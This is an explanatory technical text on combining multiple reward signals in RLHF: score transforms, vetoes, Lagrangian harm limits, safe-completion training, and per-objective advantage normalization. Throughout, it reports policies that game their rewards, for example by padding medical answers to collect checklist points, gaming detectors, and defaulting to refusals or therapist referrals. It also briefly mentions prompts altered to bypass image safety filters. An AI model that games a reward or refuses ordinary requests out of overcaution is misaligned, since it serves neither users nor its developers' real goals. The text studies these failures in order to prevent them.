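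The transform works because it puts an upper limit on each score. Raising an answer's chance of being good on helpfulness from 90% to 100% adds only 0.11 to the reward. Lowering its chance on harmlessness from 90% to 20% reduces the reward by 1.50, and the loss keeps growing as the harmlessness score falls. The limit also reduces the incentive for reward hacking. With raw scores and β = 1, improving an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times more probable relative to the alternative. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reward model can't reliably detect such a small improvement, so a tenfold shift would mostly reflect its errors.

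The developer still makes a value judgment when choosing the reference. A low reference is easy to beat, so the policy soon gains little more reward from that objective and training concentrates on the others. In their single-objective runs, Wang and colleagues used a generic refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so there they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers to each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed.

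They tested the combined reward on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF and compared it with ordinary weighted sums, trying nine weights and reporting the best. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model not used in training scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed reward produced more wins in best-of-n selection and in PPO training, where its advantage grew as the policy moved further from the starting model.

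This measure of success matches the goal built into the transform, so it somewhat favors the method. Separate runs on helpfulness and on harmlessness provide better evidence. In those runs, policies trained on raw scores increasingly used two shortcuts, writing lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional, and the transform greatly reduced both. The assumption that the judgments are independent is less secure. A rater who notices that an answer gives instructions for a crime may also rate it as less helpful, which would make the two judgments depend on each other.

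### Combining votes, checklists and a veto

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used several of these rules together to train FLUX.2 [dev], an image generator with 32 billion parameters. Their reward has four signals.

The preference score comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million votes between pictures from Arena (formerly LMArena). The researchers repeated most of their tests with PickScore instead.

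A faithfulness checklist tests whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. A language model wrote an average of 18 yes/no questions for each of 10,000 training prompts, and a vision-language model answers them about each picture. The questions depend on one another. For example, if a violin is missing, a question about its color automatically counts as a "no". The score is the share of "yes" answers.

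Such a checklist can reward clutter, because extra objects may make the requested ones easier to recognize. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A constraint checklist therefore covers whether the picture is free of things the user didn't want.

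The last signal comes from *fault detectors*. Ban and colleagues first trained a generator without them and examined 205 of its failures. The generator had repeatedly added garbled text that nobody requested and drifted toward a photographic style when the prompt asked for something else. They wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector looks at one picture, while the style detector compares it with a picture from the original generator, because it is hard to tell from one picture whether the style has become too realistic.

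A **gate** switches an objective on or off for each prompt, because a constraint that makes sense for one prompt may be wrong for another. Someone who asks for a "cat in red moccasins" probably won't mind a rug in the background, but a spaceship "with no background" should have none. A language model labeled every prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score counts only for the strict ones, about 31% of the total. Unlike ArmoRM's learned gate, this one follows a written definition. The style detector also has a gate, which switches it off for prompts that ask for a photograph.

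Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts by hand to check the gate. They agreed with the language model about whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of them. The model called 120 prompts strict, and the researchers disagreed with the model on 20 of those, so about one in six of the pictures subject to the constraint probably shouldn't have been.

**The veto.** The detectors don't add to the reward. If one finds a fault, the reward loses any positive credit for preference:

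adjusted preference = preference − (1 if a detector finds a fault, otherwise 0) × (preference if positive, otherwise 0)

The reward is the sum of three standardized scores, with equal weights that the researchers never tuned. If a picture contains garbled text, a veto sets a positive preference score to zero before the scores are added, but leaves a negative one, such as −0.8, unchanged. Pictures without garbled text get no bonus. For example, a picture with +1.5 for preference, +0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for the constraint has a total of 1.7, which falls to 0.2 if it contains garbled text.

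They evaluated each trained generator on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared its pictures with those of the original FLUX.2, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. These are the results with the Arena preference model:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 |
| Preference only | 0.507 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraint on every prompt | 0.605 |
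| Preference, faithfulness and constraint on strict prompts | 0.642 |
| The same, with the detectors as an added reward | 0.526 |
| The same, with the detectors as a veto | 0.635 |
| Average of the 0.642 and 0.635 models | 0.660 |

Training on preference alone made pictures less faithful to their prompts than the original generator's. The pictures lost detail when faithfulness was the only reward.

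The clearest evidence that the combination rule matters comes from using the same detectors in two ways. They produced a win rate of 0.526 as an added reward and 0.635 as a veto, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the gap was about 0.09. One likely reason is that an added reward encourages the policy to satisfy the detector. A picture with no text passes the text detector, so the policy can learn to leave out text just to earn the reward.

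The evidence for the constraint gate is less consistent. With the Arena preference model, the gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 when Gemini was the judge, but only from 0.556 to 0.562 when GPT-5.4 was. With PickScore, the improvement was larger with both judges. Without the gate, the constraint could also remove harmless background detail and leave a flat white field.

The veto changed which prompts the generator handled well but didn't raise the overall win rate, since the generator trained without detectors scored 0.642. The two generators lost clearly to the original on 204 and 234 prompts, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two generators' weights, a method covered later under balancing objectives, and the win rate rose to 0.660. Averaging two checkpoints from one run gave only 0.644.

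Training the preference model on more votes also helped. The recipe without detectors reached a win rate of 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Most of the gain came from the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 votes, so a developer without millions of votes can still benefit.

People preferred the results too. In blind votes on Arena, the original FLUX.2 had a rating of 1133, the generator trained without detectors reached 1190, and the averaged model reached 1202. The averaged model's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1204 to 1224 after training without detectors and with an extra reward for rendering text correctly, which put it ahead of every open model on the leaderboard as of September 2026. The preference model was trained on votes from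 the same site, so these ratings show success with the audience whose taste the training targeted.

The researchers also ran each version with only one random seed, so differences of one or two points may be chance. They saved five checkpoints per run and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts, which somewhat inflates every win rate. Testing the chosen checkpoints on 791 outside prompts reduces this concern. On those prompts, the averaged model scored 0.601, the veto 0.563 and the added reward 0.467.

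None of the four signals measures harm, and this veto would be too weak for harmful pictures. In the example above, the faulty picture still had a reward of 0.2 after the veto, so it would get a higher reward than a clean picture whose scores added up to −0.3. For a gruesome picture, the developer would need a veto on the whole reward or a separate limit.

### Why the choice of rule sometimes makes little difference

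Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found almost no difference between combination rules. His method, called MORLAIF, uses 12 principles for text answers, such as factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons. He then combined their scores in seven ways:

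| Rule | How it combines the scores |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights fitted to human preferences |
| Minimum | The lowest score |
| Soft minimum | An average that gives low scores more weight |
| Uncertainty-weighted | The average, minus a penalty when the scores disagree |
| Lower quantile | The score one third of the way up from the bottom |
| Median | The middle score |
| Product | The 12th root of all the scores multiplied together |

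Nearly all of these rules predicted people's choices in HH-RLHF about equally well, and better than a single preference model did. (Williams left the uncertainty-weighted rule out of this test.) He also used the rules to train GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the resulting policies. Each of these policies beat one trained with a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were no larger than noise.

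Several features of this experiment could hide an effect, including the overlap between objectives. If one answer is more factual, relevant and understandable than another, any rule that rewards higher scores will choose it. Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles. In the boxer example, the rules disagreed only because each picture scored well on a different objective.

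The policy was also weak. A model like GPT-2-medium can improve on many principles at once, so it rarely has to sacrifice one for another. A stronger model already near the Pareto front has fewer ways to improve on one principle without getting worse on another. Williams found that the advantage of separate objectives over a single one shrank in larger models, but he compared the policies from different rules only at the smallest size, so his experiments don't show how much the rule matters in larger ones.

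Finally, GPT-4-Turbo judged which answer was better overall. Such a judge can miss a critical error if the rest of the answer looks impressive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model learned to answer medical questions with a checklist as the reward. Training with a weighted sum raised the model's share of checklist points on a medical benchmark from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

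The policy had learned to collect easy points. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Limiting answer length during training raised the score only to 27.1.

Changing the combination rule helped more. The researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, so meeting an easy criterion could no longer make up for missing a critical one in the same group. The physicians' score rose to 34.9. It reached 36.8 when they also rewrote each group as a single requirement with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. Scoring the whole original checklist at once worked about as well, at 36.7. All three results are averages over three seeds and remain far below the untrained model's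 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so the reward still favors long answers.

The effect of a weighted sum also depended on the subject. Scores on comparable tests of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, a few critical criteria are mixed with many that are easy to meet, so a model can easily raise the sum without meeting the critical ones. *C-MORAL* reports a similar pattern in molecule design, where averaging the objectives greatly improved easy properties but worsened others, while nonlinear rules kept the objectives balanced.

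These results suggest that the rule for combining scores matters most when objectives conflict, one of them is critical, and the policy is strong enough to find the easiest way to raise the reward. Harm and preference are likely to meet all three conditions in a good generator, though fidelity and prompt faithfulness may meet none of them in an early version.

A developer can check for this problem before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. The equivalent test for an image reward is to add gore to some pictures and improve the lighting in others. If better lighting raises the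 reward by more than the gore lowers it, the developer should change the rule before training the policy on it.

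## Setting a limit on harm

A weight on harm sets how much harm counts relative to fidelity and preference, but the developer finds out only after training how much harm the policy produces. With a constraint, the developer chooses a limit on harm, such as one violent picture in a thousand, and training finds the weight that meets it. A company can also publish such a limit and check a finished model against it, which would be hard to do with a weight of 0.25.

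A limit makes sense only if the harm score measures an absolute level, which comparisons alone don't supply. Harm below the limit must be acceptable, because a policy that meets the limit gets no credit for going lower. Some policy must also be able to meet the limit. Finally, the training prompts must resemble real use, since average harm depends on their mix. If a policy gives harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts and to no others, 1% of its answers are harmful when a tenth of the prompts are risky, and 5% are when half are risky.

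### From a limit to a penalty

Let r be the score for quality or helpfulness and c the harm score, which researchers in this area call the *cost*. With d as the limit, the problem is:

maximize: average of r(x, y), subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ d

Training a policy requires a single number to raise, so the limit has to become part of the reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a fixed penalty instead, sets out the usual method in its plainest form:

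L = average of [r(x, y) − λ × (c(x, y) − d)]

λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and it can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. If average harm is above the limit, a larger λ always lowers L further, so no policy that breaks the limit can be the solution. If average harm is below the limit, L is lowest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward. When the limit restricts the policy, average harm ends up exactly at d, and the final λ is the rate at which the policy's average reward would rise if the developer loosened the limit slightly.

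In practice, training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average harm − limit), or 0 if that is negative

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10, the limit is 2, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. The last two columns show the penalized score, r − λc, for two pictures of the boxer. The first is striking and bloody, with quality 9 and harm 6, and the second is plainer, with quality 6 and harm 1.

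| Update | Average harm | Change in λ | New λ | Bloody picture | Plain picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | **6.0** | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 4.8 | **5.3** |
| 2 | 3.0 | +0.10 | 0.80 | 4.2 | **5.2** |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 4.5 | **5.25** |

Once λ passes 0.6, the plain picture has the higher score and the policy starts to favor it. After the third batch, average harm is under the limit and the penalty decreases. A strict limit makes these updates noisy. If 1% of a policy's outputs are harmful, a batch of 100 contains no harmful output 37% of the time, so the developer needs to average harm over many batches.

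### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters compared pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, much as in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They also labeled each answer safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learned from both kinds of harm label:

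loss = −log sigmoid(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) + a yes/no term for each answer

The yes/no term is the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a limit on the cost c has a definite meaning. The comparisons teach the model which of two harmful answers is worse. When Dai and colleagues instead used the scores of a plain safety classifier, trained without the comparisons, as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the yes/no term, the cost has no usable zero, and the method reduces to a fixed weight.

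They first wrote the constraint for every possible answer: none may have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. To leave a margin, they could set the limit below zero. They update the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The update to the multiplier λ uses a running average of recent costs. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a λ of 0.5 grows by about 4% per update, while a λ of 0.1 grows by only 0.8%.

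For the policy, PPO calculates one advantage from the reward and another from the cost. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the update follows this combination:

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 3, helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight and harm three quarters. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the updates larger. Dai and colleagues also put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, with opposite signs. The factor of 1 + λ then cancels, so the strength of the pull toward the starting model doesn't depend on λ.

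The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the current model answered a set of prompts, raters labeled the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models and then the policy. After the first round, most of the risky prompts no longer produced harmful answers, so before each later round the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers themselves and added the prompts that worked. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third.

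Raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons against Alpaca-7B. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

These results show that the process as a whole worked on a weak model. They don't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because each round also brought new prompts and new labels. A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating it. Dai and colleagues trained policies on r − νc with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Low values favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and high values did the reverse. The middle values of 1 and 2 improved both but still did worse than Safe RLHF,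 as judged by GPT-4.

In theory, however, the best policy under a limit is usually also the best policy for one fixed weight, the final value of λ. The multiplier's advantage may therefore come from finding a good weight in one run, instead of searching a coarse grid, and from changing the weight as the policy changes. This still considerably reduces the amount of training for a developer who would otherwise have to train seven policies.

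Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately also helped on its own. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### Rare severe outputs

A limit on the average cost can permit terrible outputs if they are rare, because the low costs of ordinary answers offset them. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero.

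In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank, so that the median is compared with the median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every rank. Their method adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. The developer can give the worst ranks more weight, or count only those.

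A policy can meet the constraint even if its worst responses become more harmful, because the constraint adds up the improvements without subtracting the increases in harm at other ranks. Suppose the new policy lowers the harm score by 12 points at 95% of ranks and raises it by 50 at the worst 5%. The total improvement is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which meets the requirement of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used in their tests. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training. Putting the weight on the worst ranks mostly fixes the problem.

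They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 97% for the version that counted only the worst ranks. As intended, that version had lower costs among its worst answers in exchange for a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF. It and two other versions were also less helpful than Safe RLHF. The version that weighted all ranks equally did no better than Safe RLHF on safety, with 92% of its answers safe.

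The same cost model was used to train and grade these policies, so an outside test is more informative. On HarmBench, a set of deliberately harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the worst-ranks version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, and the rest were ties. The results varied by 7 or 8 points between seeds, so this difference could be due to chance. The best version, which gave progressively more weight to worse ranks, won 30% of comparisons and lost 21%. The argument for limiting the worst outputs is sound, but the measured benefit so far is small.

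Methods of this kind cannot control a harm that the cost model fails to detect. Limits on rare outputs are especially vulnerable, because the cost model has the fewest labels for the rarest harms.

### When the policy and the multiplier overshoot

The multiplier λ responds to harm that the policy has already produced. By the time the policy is safe enough, λ may be too high, so the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls, the policy grows more harmful, and the cycle repeats. Theory guarantees that the average of the policies from training approaches the best one, but this guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one a developer releases.

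*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows how this happens in a simple case. Each update changes x to raise the product x × y and changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates circle the solution, and each one increases the distance from it by 0.5%. After 1,000 updates, the distance is about 145 times what it was at the start.

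Their remedy is to predict the next policy and multiplier and calculate the real update from the prediction. For the multiplier, the version in their experiments replaces the current excess over the limit with:

2 × current excess − previous excess

If average harm was 2 points over the limit in the previous batch and is 0.5 over now, the ordinary rule still raises λ. The predictive rule uses 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 and starts lowering λ, because harm is falling fast.

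Li and colleagues prove that with this change the last policy approaches the optimal one, and that a bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin, that the scores are bounded, that the starting model gives every allowed output some probability, and that the policy can take any set of probabilities. For a neural network, they prove that training comes within some distance of the optimal policy, and that this distance depends on the errors in estimating and fitting each update. "Optimal" refers to the learned scores, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the outputs are safe.

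They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The predictive version ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the version with ordinary updates. However, they chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The learning rates were about five times Safe RLHF's for the policy and more than ten times for the multiplier. The experiment is good evidence that prediction makes training more tolerant of poor settings, but it doesn't show that well-tuned ordinary training has a serious problem.

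### How AI companies have combined safety and helpfulness

Published methods from AI companies often use simpler rules than an adjustable multiplier. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate safety and helpfulness reward models. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. For example, if the prompt is untagged, an answer with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9. Lowering its safety score to 0.14 would reduce the reward to 0.14. (Meta rescaled these numbers before training.) On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, which left the rest for the prompt tags to catch.

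Training taught chat models of that period mainly to sort requests into safe ones, which they should answer fully, and unsafe ones, which they should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in OpenAI's model o3. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, o3 refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem. The approach works worst for *dual-use* requests, where the same information can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

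OpenAI's replacement, *safe-completion* training, judges the answer instead of the request. The reward is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that follows the company's content policy gets 1 for safety, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview without dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.60, so training favors the overview. The bare refusal could have earned the maximum reward if the model were rewarded for refusing correctly.

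Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores does not enforce a strict limit. An answer with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.7 would still beat the overview, so the ranking depends heavily on how much the safety model lowers the score for minor violations.

Before this stage, OpenAI also trains the model on three kinds of example answers: full answers, answers limited to safe general guidance, and refusals that suggest an alternative. OpenAI changed its written policy to match. For illicit behavior, the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, though the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to hurt someone.

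The researchers compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, where only the safety training differed, and in released models, where GPT-5 Thinking differed from o3 in many other ways too. People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 real user prompts related to illicit behavior:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
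| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled rows are the best evidence about the training method, and they show a large gain in helpfulness with little change in overall safety. In automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts, the safety gain in the controlled experiment came mainly from dual-use requests, while safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but some of that difference must exist because GPT-5 Thinking is a stronger model.

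The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. Training with a multiplier on the average harm score would reward this kind of improvement, but training with a limit on the share of unsafe answers would not.

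Later work also avoids rewarding safety alone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with a safety classifier as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing a very large share of requests. A hybrid reward that also penalized excessive refusal avoided this surge in refusals and still raised the model's safety score, measured by a different classifier, from about 60 to over 97. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

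A penalty for refusing needs careful weighting. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model, which accepts text and images, to ask questions when a request may be risky. Its reward is a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the safety weight and the refusal penalty were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers. The researchers solved this by making the safety weight much larger. The swings resemble those that Li and colleagues describe, but an overshooting multiplier can't have caused them because the weights here were fixed.

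### Training image generators to produce less harm

Faithfulness to the prompt conflicts with harmlessness when the prompt asks for a sexual or violent picture. An image generator that learns only to match its prompts will get better at producing explicit images on request. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing what counts as a match.

Their reward uses HPSv2, a preference model that turns images and prompts into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores how closely they align. The researchers subtract the average vector of some unsafe descriptions from the average vector of some safe ones to get a "safety direction". If a prompt points toward the unsafe side, they add half of this direction to its vector before measuring the match. In a simplified case with two numbers, one for the scene and one for safety, a prompt at (0.95, −0.30) moves to (0.95, 0.20).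 Before the shift, an explicit image that fits the prompt exactly scores 1.00 and a clothed version of the same scene scores 0.87. After the shift, the explicit image scores 0.87 and the clothed version scores 1.00.

They used this reward to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, with GRPO. The prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity and 7,100 ordinary descriptions of objects. They then tested it on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images:

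| Version | Nudity detections | Images judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 646 | 48.9% |
| Main version | 31 | 18.1% |
| Version with only unsafe descriptions | 15 | 33.4% |

The paper's summary reports 15 detections and an 18% inappropriate rate together, but the two figures come from different versions. The main version is the better choice. The detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the totals are 304 for the original, 4 for the main version and 3 for the other version. The main version also reduced violent and shocking images, although all its unsafe training prompts were about nudity.

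The evidence on quality is mixed. Accuracy on a test of objects, colors and positions rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, probably in large part because the training included similar prompts; with the nudity prompts alone, it reached 44.1%. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the generator's own images and reasonably argue that FID doesn't measure perceived quality directly. However, they don't report people's ratings, which could settle whether the images look worse.

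Another experiment used a reward that only penalized images for matching unsafe prompts. Nudity nearly disappeared, but FID rose from 91 to 167 on that test and the images matched their prompts less well. With the shifted reward, FID was 99 and there was even less nudity. An image generator can score well on a harm-only reward by producing bad pictures, just as a chatbot can by refusing everything.

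Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to control it. Every few steps, this network looks at a summary of the unfinished image and decides how strongly to suppress the unsafe part of the next change. The reward for the finished image is a weighted sum:

final reward = λa × aesthetic score − λu × unsafe score + λv × prompt match

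The λs here are fixed weights. The control network also receives a reward during generation whenever the predicted unsafe score falls, and a small penalty for intervening and for moving the image away from its original course. Han and Lee tested the network on ordinary unsafe prompts and on prompts that known attack methods had altered to get past safety filters.

| Generator | Unsafe images, ordinary unsafe prompts | Unsafe images, altered prompts | FID (lower is better) | Prompt match |
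|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% | 49% | 14.4 | 0.33 |
| With control network | 21% | 17% | 15.8 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 44% | 52% | 14.0 | 0.32 |
| With control network | 23% | 19% | 16.3 | 0.30 |

On ordinary unsafe prompts, the control network was about as safe as SAFREE, the best existing method, which needs no reinforcement learning. On altered prompts it did better, producing 19% unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 3.0 compared with SAFREE's 23%, and it lost less image quality. These figures come from the same detectors that supplied the reward, but Han and Lee report that the network also beat SAFREE according to a classifier they hadn't used in training.

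Removing the final reward, which contains the aesthetic and prompt-match terms, raised FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15.8 to 18.4 and lowered the prompt match from 0.31 to 0.27, but raised the share of unsafe images by only two or three percentage points. Without the step-by-step rewards during generation, that share rose to about 30%. In this system, the step-by-step rewards account for most of the reduction in harm, and the final reward mostly protects quality.

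Neither image method sets a limit on harm, and both still produce inappropriate images for roughly a fifth of the risky prompts. A developer who needed to keep that rate to 1% could replace Han and Lee's fixed weight on the unsafe score with a multiplier that rises whenever the detector flags more than 1% of recent images. The limit would cover only the harm that the detector can recognize, and quality could fall much more under such a strict limit than it did in the results measured here.

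## Updating the model from several rewards

A sensible reward can still train a policy badly. The training algorithm turns the scores into advantages, then uses the advantages to update the network's parameters. An objective can lose influence at either step, even if it has a high weight in the reward.

### When different scores give the same advantage

Suppose one yes/no check tests whether the violinist's hands are well formed, and another tests whether the picture shows a bridge. The policy makes two pictures for a prompt. If the first picture fails both checks and the second passes one, their total rewards are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the group's average total and divides by its standard deviation, so the better picture's advantage is:

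totals of 0 and 1: (1 − 0.5) / 0.71 = 0.71

totals of 0 and 2: (2 − 1) / 1.41 = 0.71

Passing the second check earns nothing extra. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs. The other common formula gives an advantage of 1 in both cases.)

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use this example to argue for normalizing each score separately before adding:

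advantage on one objective = (score − group average of that score) / group standard deviation of that score

total advantage = weighted sum of the advantages on all objectives

If the two pictures differ on only one check, the better one gets an advantage of 0.71 from that check and 0 from the other. If one picture is better on both checks, it gets 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. GDPO then normalizes the total advantages over the whole training batch, which stops the updates from growing as the developer adds objectives. All prompts in the batch share the same divisor, so a picture that is better on both checks still has twice the advantage of one that is better on only one. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

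Separate normalization doesn't remove every tie. When two equally weighted scores add up to the same total for every output, their normalized advantages are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added. This happens in an example from Liu and colleagues, in which three outputs each pass exactly one of two checks. They state that GDPO gives these outputs nonzero advantages, but that is true only of the advantages on each check before they are added.

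They tested GDPO on small language models learning to call software tools. One reward, 0 or 1, checked the format of the answer, and the other, from −3 to 3, measured how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice as large, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and formatting by 0.6. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so part of the gain may come from equalizing the scales. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also give the two cases above different advantages, 0.5 and 1, but in the experiment the smaller model trained that way never learned the format.

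The mathematics experiment used two rewards with the same range, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
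| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives for all three models, though both methods lowered accuracy. On four other test sets, the two methods differed by less than a point in accuracy for the two larger models, and each was sometimes ahead.

### The cost of normalizing each score

Separate normalization can exaggerate trivial differences, just as standardizing over a batch can, and the effect is extreme with only two outputs. Suppose picture A scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.990 for harmlessness, while picture B scores 0.3 and 0.991. GRPO would favor A, whose total is about 0.6 higher. GDPO gives A +0.71 for fidelity and −0.71 for harmlessness, so its total advantage is 0. The 0.001 difference in harmlessness, which is almost certainly noise in the reward model, cancels the 0.6 difference in fidelity.

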